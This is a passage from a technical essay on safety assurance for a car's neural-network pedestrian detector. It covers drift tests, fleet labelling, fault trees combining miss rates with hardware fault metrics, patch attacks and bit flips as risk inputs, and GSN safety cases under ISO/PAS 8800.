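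Suppose the on-board monitors normally flag 2.0% of images, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and the rate rises to 2.5% in November. With δ = 0.1 and λ = 3, the test raises an alarm after about 8 days. If the daily values are independent, it gives a false alarm about once in 19 months. A simple alarm that triggers when the daily rate exceeds 3.2% has a similar false-alarm rate but takes 25 days on average to detect the same rise.

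Whether a test detects drift also depends on the reference data. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to consecutive windows, which works for sudden changes such as a software release. But if the share of pedestrians in hooded coats rises from 10% to 40% over 20 weeks, consecutive weeks differ by only 1.5 percentage points, far below the threshold of 7.3 points. Measured against a fixed summer reference, the difference would pass the threshold in about the fifth week.

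The same system also runs a Page–Hinkley test and counts outliers by Mahalanobis distance, and it raises an alarm only if all three methods agree. This reduces false alarms, but each method is meant to find a different kind of change, so the system can miss any change that only one of them detects.

A test can detect a change only if it affects the chosen numbers. For example, a test on image brightness would miss the hooded coats. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) makes the same point about malware data and describes maximum mean discrepancy, a two-sample test that compares many features at once. Another option is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. If it does clearly better than chance on data it has not seen, the distributions differ. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), such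 a classifier also gives each sample a score, which helps engineers find where the two datasets differ. For the pedestrian detector, they could look through the highest-scoring images and see the coats.

### Why the fleet still needs labels

All these tests detect changes in the inputs or outputs, so none of them can show that the correct answer has changed. When the manufacturer redefines electric scooter riders as pedestrians, for example, the images and confidence scores stay the same. Even for input shift, an alarm doesn't show whether the miss rate has risen. The confidence scores in the example also come only from pedestrians the network found.

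Ferreira and colleagues conclude that manufacturers have to record frames and sensor values, label them later and repeat the evaluation periodically, because the correct answers are often unavailable while the system is running. A modest labelled sample can be enough. Suppose annotators check 200 independent pedestrians from the fleet each month, and the team investigates if the network missed 25 or more. At the normal miss rate of 7.5%, this happens by chance in less than 1% of months. If the miss rate has doubled to 15%, the team has about an 86% chance of finding out in the first month.

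The cars should choose most of these images at random. If they upload only images that the monitor flagged, the sample will contain few of the errors that the monitor can't detect. Annotators must also follow the current definition of a pedestrian.

### Monitoring safety instead of strangeness

Many alarms from these tests will be about harmless changes. *Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025), a short position paper, argues that researchers should therefore stop concentrating on systems that detect a shift and then abstain from deciding. Such systems raise alarms about conditions that the network can handle, and people learn to ignore the alarms. Abstaining also leaves the system without an action when no human is there to help. Lin and Lee propose monitoring the safety property itself and altering unfamiliar inputs so that the network can process them.

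The argument against abstaining is particularly convincing for emergency braking. In the earlier example, the detector failed to confirm a pedestrian in about 4% of emergencies in falling snow. Switching the function off whenever it snowed would avoid some false braking, but it would also lose the successful detections in the other 96% of emergencies. It would not help in the 4%, because the driver already has to brake in those cases.

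Monitoring safety directly is harder than the proposal suggests. Lin and Lee describe a monitor that predicts how the car and the obstacles will move, calculates by what margin a safety rule will hold, and allows for more error when its recent predictions have been poor. If the camera network misses a pedestrian and no other sensor finds her, the monitor will predict a clear path and a comfortable margin. Lin and Lee acknowledge that the monitor must keep working when conditions change. In simulations with fixed and moving obstacles, they report timely alarms and high recall, but they give no figures, and the method isn't yet fast enough for real-time use. Its statistical guarantee holds under any shift, but guarantees of this type generally limit the share of errors over a long run, so they can't rule out an error in an emergency.

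The evidence that systems can recover accuracy on unfamiliar images is also limited. A learned program selected corrections, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, to make these images more like the training data. This partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers in bad weather. A carmaker would also have to show that the corrections never erase a pedestrian.

Direct monitoring is also slow at fleet level, because dangerous failures are rare. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day together meet ten emergencies a day. At the budgeted rate of 2 failures in 10,000, the network would cause one failure to brake about every 500 days. If the rate rose tenfold, the manufacturer would still wait about 50 days on average for the first one. A test on the inputs could raise an alarm weeks earlier, before anyone is hurt. Even a harmless shift may need attention.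 Hodge and colleagues point out that the safety case is based on a particular operating domain and can't guarantee safety outside it.

Lin and Lee's argument therefore holds for deciding when the car should intervene, but not for deciding when engineers should look at new data. A needless alarm could make the car brake suddenly on a motorway, whereas engineers would only lose a few hours to labelling.

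### How BMW watches its fleet

BMW monitors cars equipped with its Level 3 traffic-jam system because, according to Werling and colleagues, its engineers may have overlooked a hazardous scenario or made assumptions that don't hold on real roads. How often scenarios occur may also change over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves.

Their example concerns *minimal-risk manoeuvres*, in which a car that can't continue normally brings itself to a safe state, typically by stopping. A dedicated team analyses every such manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock. If incidents cluster unexpectedly in one area or on one stretch of road, predefined criteria require BMW to shut the system down there immediately. This is closer to direct monitoring than to a drift test, since the team counts manoeuvres rather than measuring how unusual the images are.

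Werling and colleagues don't give the criteria, but BMW has to set them carefully to avoid false clusters. Suppose a stretch of road normally has two manoeuvres a week. Seven or more would occur by chance in only 0.45% of weeks, but across 1,000 such stretches, a threshold of seven would produce four or five false clusters every week. A threshold of ten would produce about one every 21 weeks.

Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating within expected norms, but publish no figures. Counting these manoeuvres also misses failures that the car doesn't detect, such as a network overlooking a pedestrian, because the car performs a manoeuvre only when something in it has registered a problem.

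The pedestrian detector has no minimal-risk manoeuvre because the driver remains in charge. Its manufacturer could count how often the driver braked hard while the detector reported no pedestrian, or how often the radar found an obstacle and the camera network did not. Annotators would need to check the recordings before such a count could serve as a safety performance indicator, because drivers also brake hard for cats, potholes and missed turnings.

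## Combining AI metrics with hardware fault metrics

By this stage the team has miss rates for different conditions, attack success rates, the diagnostic coverage of its monitors and an FMEDA for the processor. A fault tree can combine these, but they first need to be in the same unit, because the miss rates are shares of images, the attack success rates are shares of approaches, and the FMEDA gives failures per hour.

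Other analysts have extended fault trees beyond broken parts. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a method that adapts fault trees and event trees to functional insufficiencies. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) cites work by Zeller on a tree that covers both functional safety and SOTIF. ISO 21448 opposes treating insufficiencies as equivalent to faults, because they need different remedies. Werling and colleagues at BMW counter that keeping two frameworks consistent takes extra work. Although the remedies differ, a pedestrian's risk is the sum of the risks from both kinds of failure, so the team has to add them somewhere in the analysis.

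### Targets for the network and its monitors

Burton sets out what the machine-learning side has to contribute. Whenever an input i meets a set of assumptions A, for example that the car is inside its operational design domain, the network's output must satisfy a guarantee G, for example that it detects every pedestrian within the critical distance. The measured failure rate is

λ_ML = #{i : A(i) and not G(i)} / #{i : A(i)}

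λ_ML is a share of inputs, not a rate per hour as the symbol λ might suggest. The system is acceptably safe if 1 − λ_ML ≥ AC, where AC is the lowest tolerable probability of meeting the guarantee. If each input represents an entire emergency, the pedestrian detector's limit of 2 failures in 10,000 gives an AC of 0.9998.

Testing the finished system as a black box will typically not be enough to establish this. The team therefore lists the properties that matter, such as robustness or the miss rate in snow, and numbers them from 1 to n. For each property k, it needs test evidence E_k from a sample S_k that reaches a validation target VT_k. It also needs a run-time measure that detects a share OT_k of the remaining errors, and this share must reach a required diagnostic coverage DC_k:

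E_k(S_k) ≥ VT_k and OT_k(S_k) ≥ DC_k, for every k from 1 to n ⇒_ind 1 − λ_ML ≥ AC

The two targets for a property depend on each other. If a filter removes most false alarms, developers can tune the network to miss fewer pedestrians, even if it then raises more false alarms. There may be no effective run-time measure for some missed pedestrians, and then the network itself has to meet a stricter target.

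The subscript "ind" marks the step as inductive, so the evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Burton calls the remaining gap a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible. A proof would have to cover every input that meets the assumptions, but the team has tested only a sample, and nobody can fully describe how often each kind of input occurs on real roads. The formula for λ_ML also counts all inputs equally, so its result is wrong if the mix of inputs in the test set doesn't match the mix on real roads. The list of properties may also be incomplete. If it omits people carrying ladders, a detector could miss them even though it meets its targets for snow, night and patterned jackets.

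The scheme also has no rule for combining the numbers. It requires every target to be met, but it doesn't show whether a miss rate of 10% and a coverage of 90% are enough for an AC of 0.9998. The team needs a model of the braking function to find out.

### Familiar and shifted conditions in one sum

All values in this example are assumed. The network misses 10% of pedestrians in single images under familiar conditions and 20% under shifted conditions, such as northern winter weather. Shifted conditions account for 5% of emergencies. As before, the car fails to brake if the network misses the pedestrian in at least 7 of 12 images. A fault tree represents this failure as a voting gate with 12 inputs. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of the failure.

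| Conditions | Share of emergencies | Miss rate per image | Failures per emergency in these conditions | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 0.10 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shifted | 5% | 0.20 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.95 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All | 100% | 0.105 | | 2.43 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total of 2.4 in 10,000 exceeds the network's budget of 2 in 10,000. Shifted conditions cause 80% of the failures, although they raise the average miss rate only from 10% to 10.5%.

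Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the failures in shifted conditions early enough for the car to brake automatically. The contribution from shifted conditions falls to about 0.20 × 10⁻⁴, and the total falls to about 0.7 × 10⁻⁴. In the fault tree, an AND gate joins the network's failure to the monitor's failure. The monitor's 10% miss rate must apply specifically to the network's failures in shifted conditions. If heavy snow blinds both the camera and the monitor's radar, for example, a coverage figure from dry roads would be too high.

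Coverage as low as 22% meets the budget only if shifted conditions make up no more than 5% of emergencies. If a winter raises their share to 30%, a monitor with 22% coverage leaves about 9.5 failures in 10,000, nearly five times the budget. With 90% coverage, the total is 1.5 in 10,000, which is within the budget. The team should base the required coverage on the worst season in the markets where it is willing to sell, rather than on the yearly average.

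Uncertainty about the miss rates also matters. Werling and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of events such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, from epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that shrinks with more data. They carry both through to the final risk estimate. Suppose the team knows only that the miss rate in familiar conditions is either 5% or 15%, with equal probability. The average is still 10%, but the expected failure probability is about 3.4 in 10,000 instead of 0.5, because a 15% miss rate raises the failure probability far more than a 5% rate lowers it. A team that enters only its best estimate into the tree will therefore underestimate the failure probability.

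### When the images fail together

The binomial figures also assume that each miss is independent of the others. Hardware engineers have a simple way of relaxing this assumption for redundant parts. They estimate a beta factor, the share of failures that strike all the parts at once. For the detector, let β be the share of missed images that belong to approaches in which the network misses the pedestrian every time. With a miss rate p per image,

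P(failure to brake) ≈ β · p + P(at least 7 independent misses)

At p = 0.1, the second term is 0.5 in 10,000. If β is 0.15%, the first term adds 1.5 in 10,000 and uses up the rest of the budget. If β is 1%, the total is about 10 in 10,000. The total therefore exceeds the budget if more than about one missed image in 670 comes from an approach that the network misses completely, and a single unfamiliar kind of coat could easily account for that many.

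*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle while the car's perception system dropped detections. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a rule based on such gaps. In its example, a car is approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and another 5 lead to a crash. Here too, treating the misses as independent gives an unrealistically small probability, 10⁻¹⁴ for 14 misses in a row at a miss rate of 10%.

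*The missing link* (2021), which describes a safety case for perception components, handles the problem with a separate "linking expression" for each driving condition. Each expression bounds the probability of a hazardous sequence using the error patterns in single frames. For the pedestrian detector, the team could use one expression for clear days and another for snow. The team would have to fit each expression to recorded approaches, since data on isolated images contain no information about β.

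### The patterned jacket in the fault tree

A physical pattern can defeat all 12 images at once. In the pedestrian test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, the detector found a person holding a blank sheet of paper with a confidence above 0.9 and failed completely when the sheet carried the pattern. At 20 images a second, the gap of more than two seconds in that test would span over 40 images. The binomial formula is useless here, and the branch for the jacket becomes

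P(failure from the jacket) = a · s

where a is the share of emergencies in which the pedestrian wears the jacket and s is the share of those in which the car then fails to brake. Tests can measure s, provided that they use whole approaches. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report a 32.57% success rate for a patch against a model, yet a single pedestrian with the pattern never stopped the car.

The frequency a is difficult to estimate. The monitored network uses 0.67 × 10⁻⁴ of its budget, which leaves 1.33 × 10⁻⁴. If the pattern always works, the budget holds only while fewer than one emergency in 7,500 involves a wearer. If the fleet had recorded 10,000 emergencies and none involved a wearer, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be 3 in 10,000 for a random event with a stable frequency. For an attack, that limit describes only the past, because the frequency could rise suddenly if a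 fashion company started selling the pattern.

Specialists disagree about whether to put attacks on the same scale as accidents. *Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017) argues that a definition of safety risk can cover security risk, but concedes that a person's decision to launch an attack is not primarily based on probability. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) objects that targeted attacks don't occur randomly, and notes that the security standard ISO 27005 uses the term "likelihood" instead of probability. The first paper may be right about the mathematics, since a · s is a valid formula, but the analyst still has no value for a.

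The team can treat the jacket in three ways:

| Treatment | What the team claims | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional requirement | The car brakes in time for the wearer in at least 95% of approaches | Tests with a stated class of patterns | Gives no total risk |
| Scenario bound | The budget holds while fewer than one emergency in 380 involves a wearer | The same tests and a judgment about frequency | The frequency can exceed the bound overnight |
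| Separate security claim | The attack is hard to carry out, and the company responds to new patterns | A TARA and a watch on published attacks | The safety team may assume that somebody else has dealt with the jacket |

The figure of 380 comes from the conditional requirement. If the car fails for at most 5% of wearers, a can be as high as 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ / 0.05, or one in 376.

The conditional requirement is still the best basis, as it was when the team set its targets. It also fits *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026), which argues that scenarios, likelihoods and consequences describe risk only under one interpretation of likelihood. Interpreting likelihood as possibility gives separate adversarial and safety measures, and no single perspective reveals all of a system's vulnerabilities. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance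 of Safety and Security* (2019) also rejects a single measure for safety and security but accepts probability for sensitivity analysis. The scenario bound is worth reporting next to the test result because it shows managers how common the jacket may become before they have to act. The security claim is also needed because someone has to notice when a new pattern appears.

An *attack-fault tree* can show all this in one diagram of basic component failures and attack steps, each with its own values. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) warns against combining safety and security metrics into one, and offers an algorithm for Pareto analysis, which keeps several measures side by side. For the detector, the analyst might pair the attacker's spending with the probability of a failure to brake. With no spending, the probability is 0.7 in 10,000. If someone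 spends 50 euros on a jacket whose pattern works in 5% of approaches, it is about 500 in 10,000 for that person. Both figures are useful, and averaging them would hide the second.

### Failures per hour and failures per emergency

Burton defers to the functional safety standards for faults in the computer that runs the network, so the team has to add the hardware branch. The FMEDA at the start of the analysis gave undetected processor faults a rate of 2.8 FIT, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. It seems natural to divide this by the emergency rate of one per 1,000 hours, which gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ failures per emergency.

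That division assumes that a failed processor stays in the car until the next emergency reveals the fault. A processor that stops delivering detections harms nobody on an empty road. What matters is whether it is still broken when a pedestrian steps out. If λ_res is the rate of undetected faults and τ is the average time for which such a fault remains, then

P(processor has failed when the emergency occurs) ≈ λ_res · τ

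| What ends the fault | Average time τ | Failures per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| A test at the start of the next one-hour journey | 0.5 hours | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The next emergency | 1,000 hours | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The end of the car's life, after 9,500 hours | 4,750 hours | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The same 2.8 FIT can therefore correspond to probabilities that differ by a factor of almost 10,000. Even the highest is only a fifth of the monitored network's 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, and it counts against the four fifths of the vehicle's budget that the team set aside for hardware and other causes.

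The network's failure rate per emergency can also be converted to an hourly rate. At one emergency per 1,000 hours, 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ failures per emergency is 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 67 FIT. The PMHF limit of 100 FIT for ASIL B applies only to random hardware failures, so the design does not pass just because this figure and the processor's 2.8 FIT add up to less than 100. The network's figure would also rise to about 150 FIT in the winter with 30% shifted conditions, even with no change to the car. The team should report the three hardware metrics separately and compare the combined total with the vehicle's acceptance criterion.

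The other safety goal, not to brake hard without cause, already has an hourly limit. The earlier example of one needless braking in about 16,000 hours corresponds to 62,500 FIT, more than 600 times the ASIL B limit for hardware. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often a lorry is close behind and how badly people are hurt, which the hardware limit doesn't account for.

Some systems need a further factor for errors that have no consequence. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) converts a perception error rate into a vehicle-level failure rate with

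κ = Σ p_i · p_S,i

where p_i is the probability of driving in speed range i and p_S,i is the probability of a potentially dangerous situation in that range. For motorway driving, only 19.9% of severe perception errors could become vehicle-level failures. One severe error in 100 hours would thus mean one failure in about 500 hours. The calculation assumes that misses don't depend on speed, which the paper admits may not hold entirely. For automatic emergency braking, a dependence on speed or weather would matter even more, because the conditions that hide a pedestrian can also make an emergency more likely.

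### Hardware faults that change the network's answer

The analysis so far has treated the processor as either working or stopped, but a processor can also keep running and give different answers if radiation or low voltage flips bits in its memory. Neural networks commonly store weights as floating-point numbers, and the effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. For a weight of 0.5 in 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the top bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

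Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, studied bit flips in OpenPilot's network, using a simulated car that followed another vehicle in four scenarios. They flipped two bits at a time. To find dangerous pairs among the more than 53 billion possible, they ranked the network's weights by their influence on the predicted path, kept the top 100, and searched these for the bits that changed the path most. In some runs they also chose when the fault occurred, for example when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead with less than 2.5 seconds between them.

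| Bits flipped | Moment | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two at random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two at random in the 20 most influential weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Two found by the search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Two found by the search | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

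The last row is based on 400 simulated drives, 85.5% of which ended in an accident. The researchers looked for the worst bits to flip, so this figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve by flipping chosen bits. It is not the probability of an accident after a cosmic ray hits the memory. Bit flips therefore raise the same difficulty as the jacket, because deliberate flips, unlike accidental ones, have no rate.

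The row with random bits is weak evidence that accidental faults are harmless. In that comparison the researchers flipped only sign bits, whereas radiation can also flip exponent bits. Even 400 drives without an accident would be consistent with an accident rate of 0.7%. The severe results are also limited, because Zhao and colleagues' simulated car drives on without correcting or responding to the errors. Memory with standard error correction repairs one wrong bit in a word and detects two. It would therefore correct two wrong bits in different words, and if both were in the same word, the car could respond by reloading the weights.

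The FMEDA result depends on what share of uncorrected flips is dangerous. Suppose uncorrected flips occur at 20 FIT. An analyst who counts all of them as dangerous adds 20 FIT to the residual faults. If fault injection shows that only 1% can stop the car from braking, the analyst adds 0.2 FIT. This percentage applies only to the set of weights that was tested. When the manufacturer retrains the network to correct drift caused by winter coats, the weights change and the hardware metric may no longer be valid, so the team has to repeat the fault injection.

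Voting over 12 images also doesn't protect against a corrupted weight. The flip takes an instant, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the wrong value stays in memory and affects every image that follows. A monitor that checks the processor's arithmetic finds no error, because the processor calculates correctly with the wrong value. Checking the stored weights against a checksum would detect the corrupted weight.

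Permanent hardware faults can degrade a network without stopping it. In *FAT*, Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020) forced one channel at a time (one of a layer's parallel outputs) to a fixed value in a small image classifier. The worst fault, in an early layer, lowered accuracy from 84.57% to 50.83%, while no fault in the last two layers tested lowered it below 84.38%. They then injected such faults during training so that the network would learn to tolerate them. The usual alternative, running three copies of the hardware and taking a vote among their outputs, needs over 200% more computing and memory.

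A fault of this kind needs both sorts of measurement, because it has a rate per hour and its effect is a higher miss rate. Its contribution per emergency is

λ_fault · τ · P(failure to brake | fault)

Suppose a stuck channel occurs at 10 FIT, goes unnoticed for 4,750 hours on average and raises the miss rate to 30%. The binomial formula gives a 3.9% chance of failing to brake while the fault is present. The contribution is then 10⁻⁸ × 4,750 × 0.039, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. That is small, but the basic monitor in the FMEDA would miss the fault because the processor keeps delivering detections.

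Random bit flips are also only a rough model of the errors that occur on a real chip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a graphics processor for over three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting errors. Others included zeros, infinities and invalid numbers, and the errors followed patterns instead of being independent. According to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), simulations that change only the network's numbers can't reproduce faults that divert the program's execution. Exposing a real chip to a particle beam is more realistic, but *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes that it gives limited insight into how a fault spreads through the chip.

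The team will probably need several of these methods and at least one test of how the whole car responds. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a test bench that can inject bit flips into the processors, delay sensor data and misalign sensors while the driving software runs in a closed loop. A similar bench could show whether a minor hardware fault and light snow, each harmless alone, together make the car miss a pedestrian.

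### Whether hardware methods suit a neural network

Some safety engineers reject this approach. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI. These methods assume that parts fail at random and at rates that engineers have measured, but software and machine-learning models fail systematically, because of their design. Measuring random failures would therefore be technically infeasible for software and would not uncover the design problems that cause harm. FMEA also examines components, while many dangers arise only from the behaviour of the whole system. Khlaaf recommends system-level methods, including STPA and the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, tied to a precise operational design domain.

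Aviation practice supports part of this objection, since aviation engineers assign failure probabilities only to hardware and rely on a rigorous development process for software. Pai puts the sign detector into a fault tree because even a network that always gives the same output for the same image has a probability of failure, which depends on how often different images occur. This reasoning answers Khlaaf's main point, though Pai does not cite her.

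Pai is right that the probability exists. Khlaaf's description of machine-learning models as non-deterministic doesn't fit a fixed pedestrian detector, and she mostly has large general-purpose models in mind. Her framework ranks hazards by severity and probability, with "occasional" covering probabilities between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. She leaves open how to determine those probabilities, so she needs the kind of number that Pai calculates.

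But the number depends on both the network and the images it receives. A processor's failure rate also depends on temperature and use, but engineers can usually test those effects in advance. They can't test a network on the winter clothes people will wear ten years from now, and attacks have no fixed frequency. Pai's reply therefore works only for a stated operating domain and a limited period.

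Khlaaf's objection is strongest when it comes to discovering hazards. The calculation above gives 0.7 failures in 10,000 emergencies but does not identify hooded coats as the problem, and a fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought to include. The team needs STPA, tests on unfamiliar cities and labelled fleet data to find the missing causes.

The hardware concepts of diagnostic coverage, voting gates and probability of failure per emergency have a clear meaning for a neural network if the team measures them under stated conditions. The single-point and latent-fault metrics do not, because they divide one failure rate by the total rate of all safety-related faults, and nobody can list all the ways a network might be wrong. If a supplier quotes a single-point fault metric of 99% for a neural network, the figure most likely describes the chip that runs it.

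## Writing the safety argument and keeping it true

The fault tree gives the team a probability of failing to brake. The reasons for trusting that number belong in the safety argument, which many engineers call a safety case. The safety case connects the evidence, step by step, to the claim that the car is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

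### A fragment for the pedestrian detector

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in *goal structuring notation* (GSN), which has a shape for each kind of element:

- A *goal* (a rectangle) states a claim.
- A *strategy* (a parallelogram) explains how a goal divides into smaller goals.
- A *solution* (a circle) points to the evidence for a goal at the bottom of the tree.
- *Context* (a rounded rectangle) fixes what a goal refers to, such as the roads and the software version.
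- *Assumptions* and *justifications* (ovals) record what the team takes for granted and why it chose a strategy.

A small diamond under a goal means that the team has not developed it yet. For the braking function, the top of the tree could look like this:

- **Goal 1.** The car fails to brake in time in at most 10 of 10,000 emergencies.
  - *Context.* The operational design domain, the current definition of a pedestrian, the software version, and a driver who remains in charge.
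  - *Assumption.* One emergency occurs per 1,000 hours, and the driver brakes in time in 95% of them.
  - *Strategy.* Argue separately over each cause of a failure to brake.
    - **Goal 2.** Random hardware faults meet the ASIL B targets.
    - **Goal 3.** Printed patterns on clothing cause at most 0.4 failures in 10,000 emergencies.
    - **Goal 4.** In every region and season on sale, the network and its monitor cause at most 1.6 failures in 10,000 emergencies.
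    - **Goal 5.** All other causes stay within their share. (Undeveloped.)

Goals 3 and 4 divide the network's budget of 2 failures in 10,000 emergencies. In the combined estimate, a winter with 30% shifted conditions used about 1.5 of those 2 failures, which leaves little for the patterned jacket. If the car fails for 5% of wearers, an allowance of 0.4 failures in 10,000 is enough only if at most one emergency in 1,250 involves a wearer. The earlier limit of one in 380 holds only for the yearly average.

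The evidence at the bottom of the tree needs a metric, a threshold and test conditions:

| Goal | Evidence | Metric and threshold | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, hardware | FMEDA | Single-point fault metric at least 90%, latent-fault metric at least 60%, PMHF at most 100 FIT | Processor and monitor; 9,500 operating hours; a named source for each failure rate |
| 2, hardware | Fault injection | At most 1% of uncorrected bit flips prevent braking | Released weights; flips in every bit position; whole car in simulation |
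| 3, attacks | Track test | Car brakes in time in at least 95% of approaches, with 95% confidence | Patterns up to 40 by 50 cm; attacker has a copy of the network; 20 and 50 km/h; daylight and dusk |
| 3, attacks | Security review | A wearer in at most one emergency in 1,250 | Judgment from published attacks and clothing sales, renewed every month |
| 4, drift | Image test | Network misses at most 10% of pedestrians within the critical distance | At least 26,393 independent pedestrians for each region and season; production camera; two most recent years |
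| 4, drift | Emergency test | At most 1.6 failures in 10,000, with 95% confidence | About 19,000 independent emergencies without a failure, staged or simulated; worst season's mix of conditions |

The tree makes it easy to see that the security review is the weakest entry, because it depends on a judgment about future attackers. The tree also lacks a justification for the strategy, explaining why Goals 2 to 5 cover every cause. Unnecessary hard braking needs a separate tree.

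A tidy GSN diagram can still contain a bad argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that GSN offers little guidance on judging whether the evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes draw the tree to document decisions they have already made.

### BSI's stop-sign detector

In January 2025 BSI, Britain's national standards body, published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). In it, Richard Hawkins of the University of York builds the safety argument for a camera network that finds stop signs for an automated car.

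The vehicle-level analysis produces three requirements. The network must detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of the frames with one within 80 metres. It must rarely report a sign that isn't there, though it is unclear whether the 99% figure in this requirement refers to the share of frames or to the network's confidence. It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Hawkins then combines the three into one target for the machine-learning engineers, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

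Robustness here means keeping that 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. People outside the development team assemble the verification images and add difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A method called DeepCert then increases artificial haze until the network fails. The selected network keeps its 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

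Finding the point of failure is more useful than reporting one average score, because the vehicle's designers can act on it. Hawkins suggests, for example, that they might allow the car to operate only up to a certain level of fog. But somebody still has to work out what visibility in metres, in real fog, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to. Hawkins also wants the network to be no worse than a competent human driver in fog, and a curve of average precision against haze can't show that without data on human drivers.

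The data requirement is hard to meet. Hawkins asks for samples of each viable combination of the listed conditions, and the six lists give 1,728 combinations. The example has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. Even if every combination were viable and the images were spread evenly, each combination would have only 0.7 images per class. Hawkins uses synthetic images to fill the gap in heavy-rain data.

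The first requirement, like the pedestrian detector's per-image limit, allows consistent misses. A network could meet it even if the car drove past one stop sign in twenty without stopping.

The use case contains no deliberate attacks, ends before the car goes on sale, and assumes that others deal with hardware faults. A team that copied it for the pedestrian detector would have part of the evidence for Goal 4 and none for Goals 2 and 3.

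### Numbers and reasons in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO sells the text of ISO/PAS 8800, so Hawkins's lists of its requirements are among the better open sources on it. According to these lists, each test case for an AI component must have pass/fail criteria, which in practice usually means a metric and a threshold. The team must also justify in writing that its safety requirements are reasonable and that the chosen technology can fulfil them, and argue that its design measures are effective.

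Under the standard, verification aims to show that the system conforms to its requirements and to give confidence that it has no unintended functions or properties. A measured miss rate can show conformance, but no single number could establish that unintended functions or properties are absent. If the system meets its requirements in only part of its input space, the team must report this to the people designing the rest of the vehicle. For example, if a detector passes in rain but fails in snow, the vehicle's design needs to restrict its use in snow, and averaging the two results could hide that need.

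The existing hardware metrics still seem to apply. According to UL, a safety testing company, the standard addresses malfunctions of AI systems by tailoring Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262, which cover systems, software and supporting processes. Part 5, which contains the hardware metrics, is not among them, and Hawkins reports that the argument about random hardware faults must meet ISO 26262 itself.

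None of these open sources specifies a required miss rate or level of adversarial robustness. The report on China's new project, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, criticises current international standards on AI safety in cars for offering only general principles without detailed implementation rules. That fairly describes what manufacturers face, but a single number for all cars would bring back the problems of choosing a number at the top.

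### What AMLAS and UL 4600 add

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method that Hawkins and others developed at the University of York. It divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. The BSI use case follows much the same order. Each stage has a GSN pattern that the team fills in with its own claims and evidence, which helps the team build its argument while it trains the network instead of afterwards.

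Chen and colleagues see three limits: the evidence takes a lot of work to produce, much of the process is manual, and AMLAS focuses more on development than on systems that change in use. The third limit matters most for drift.

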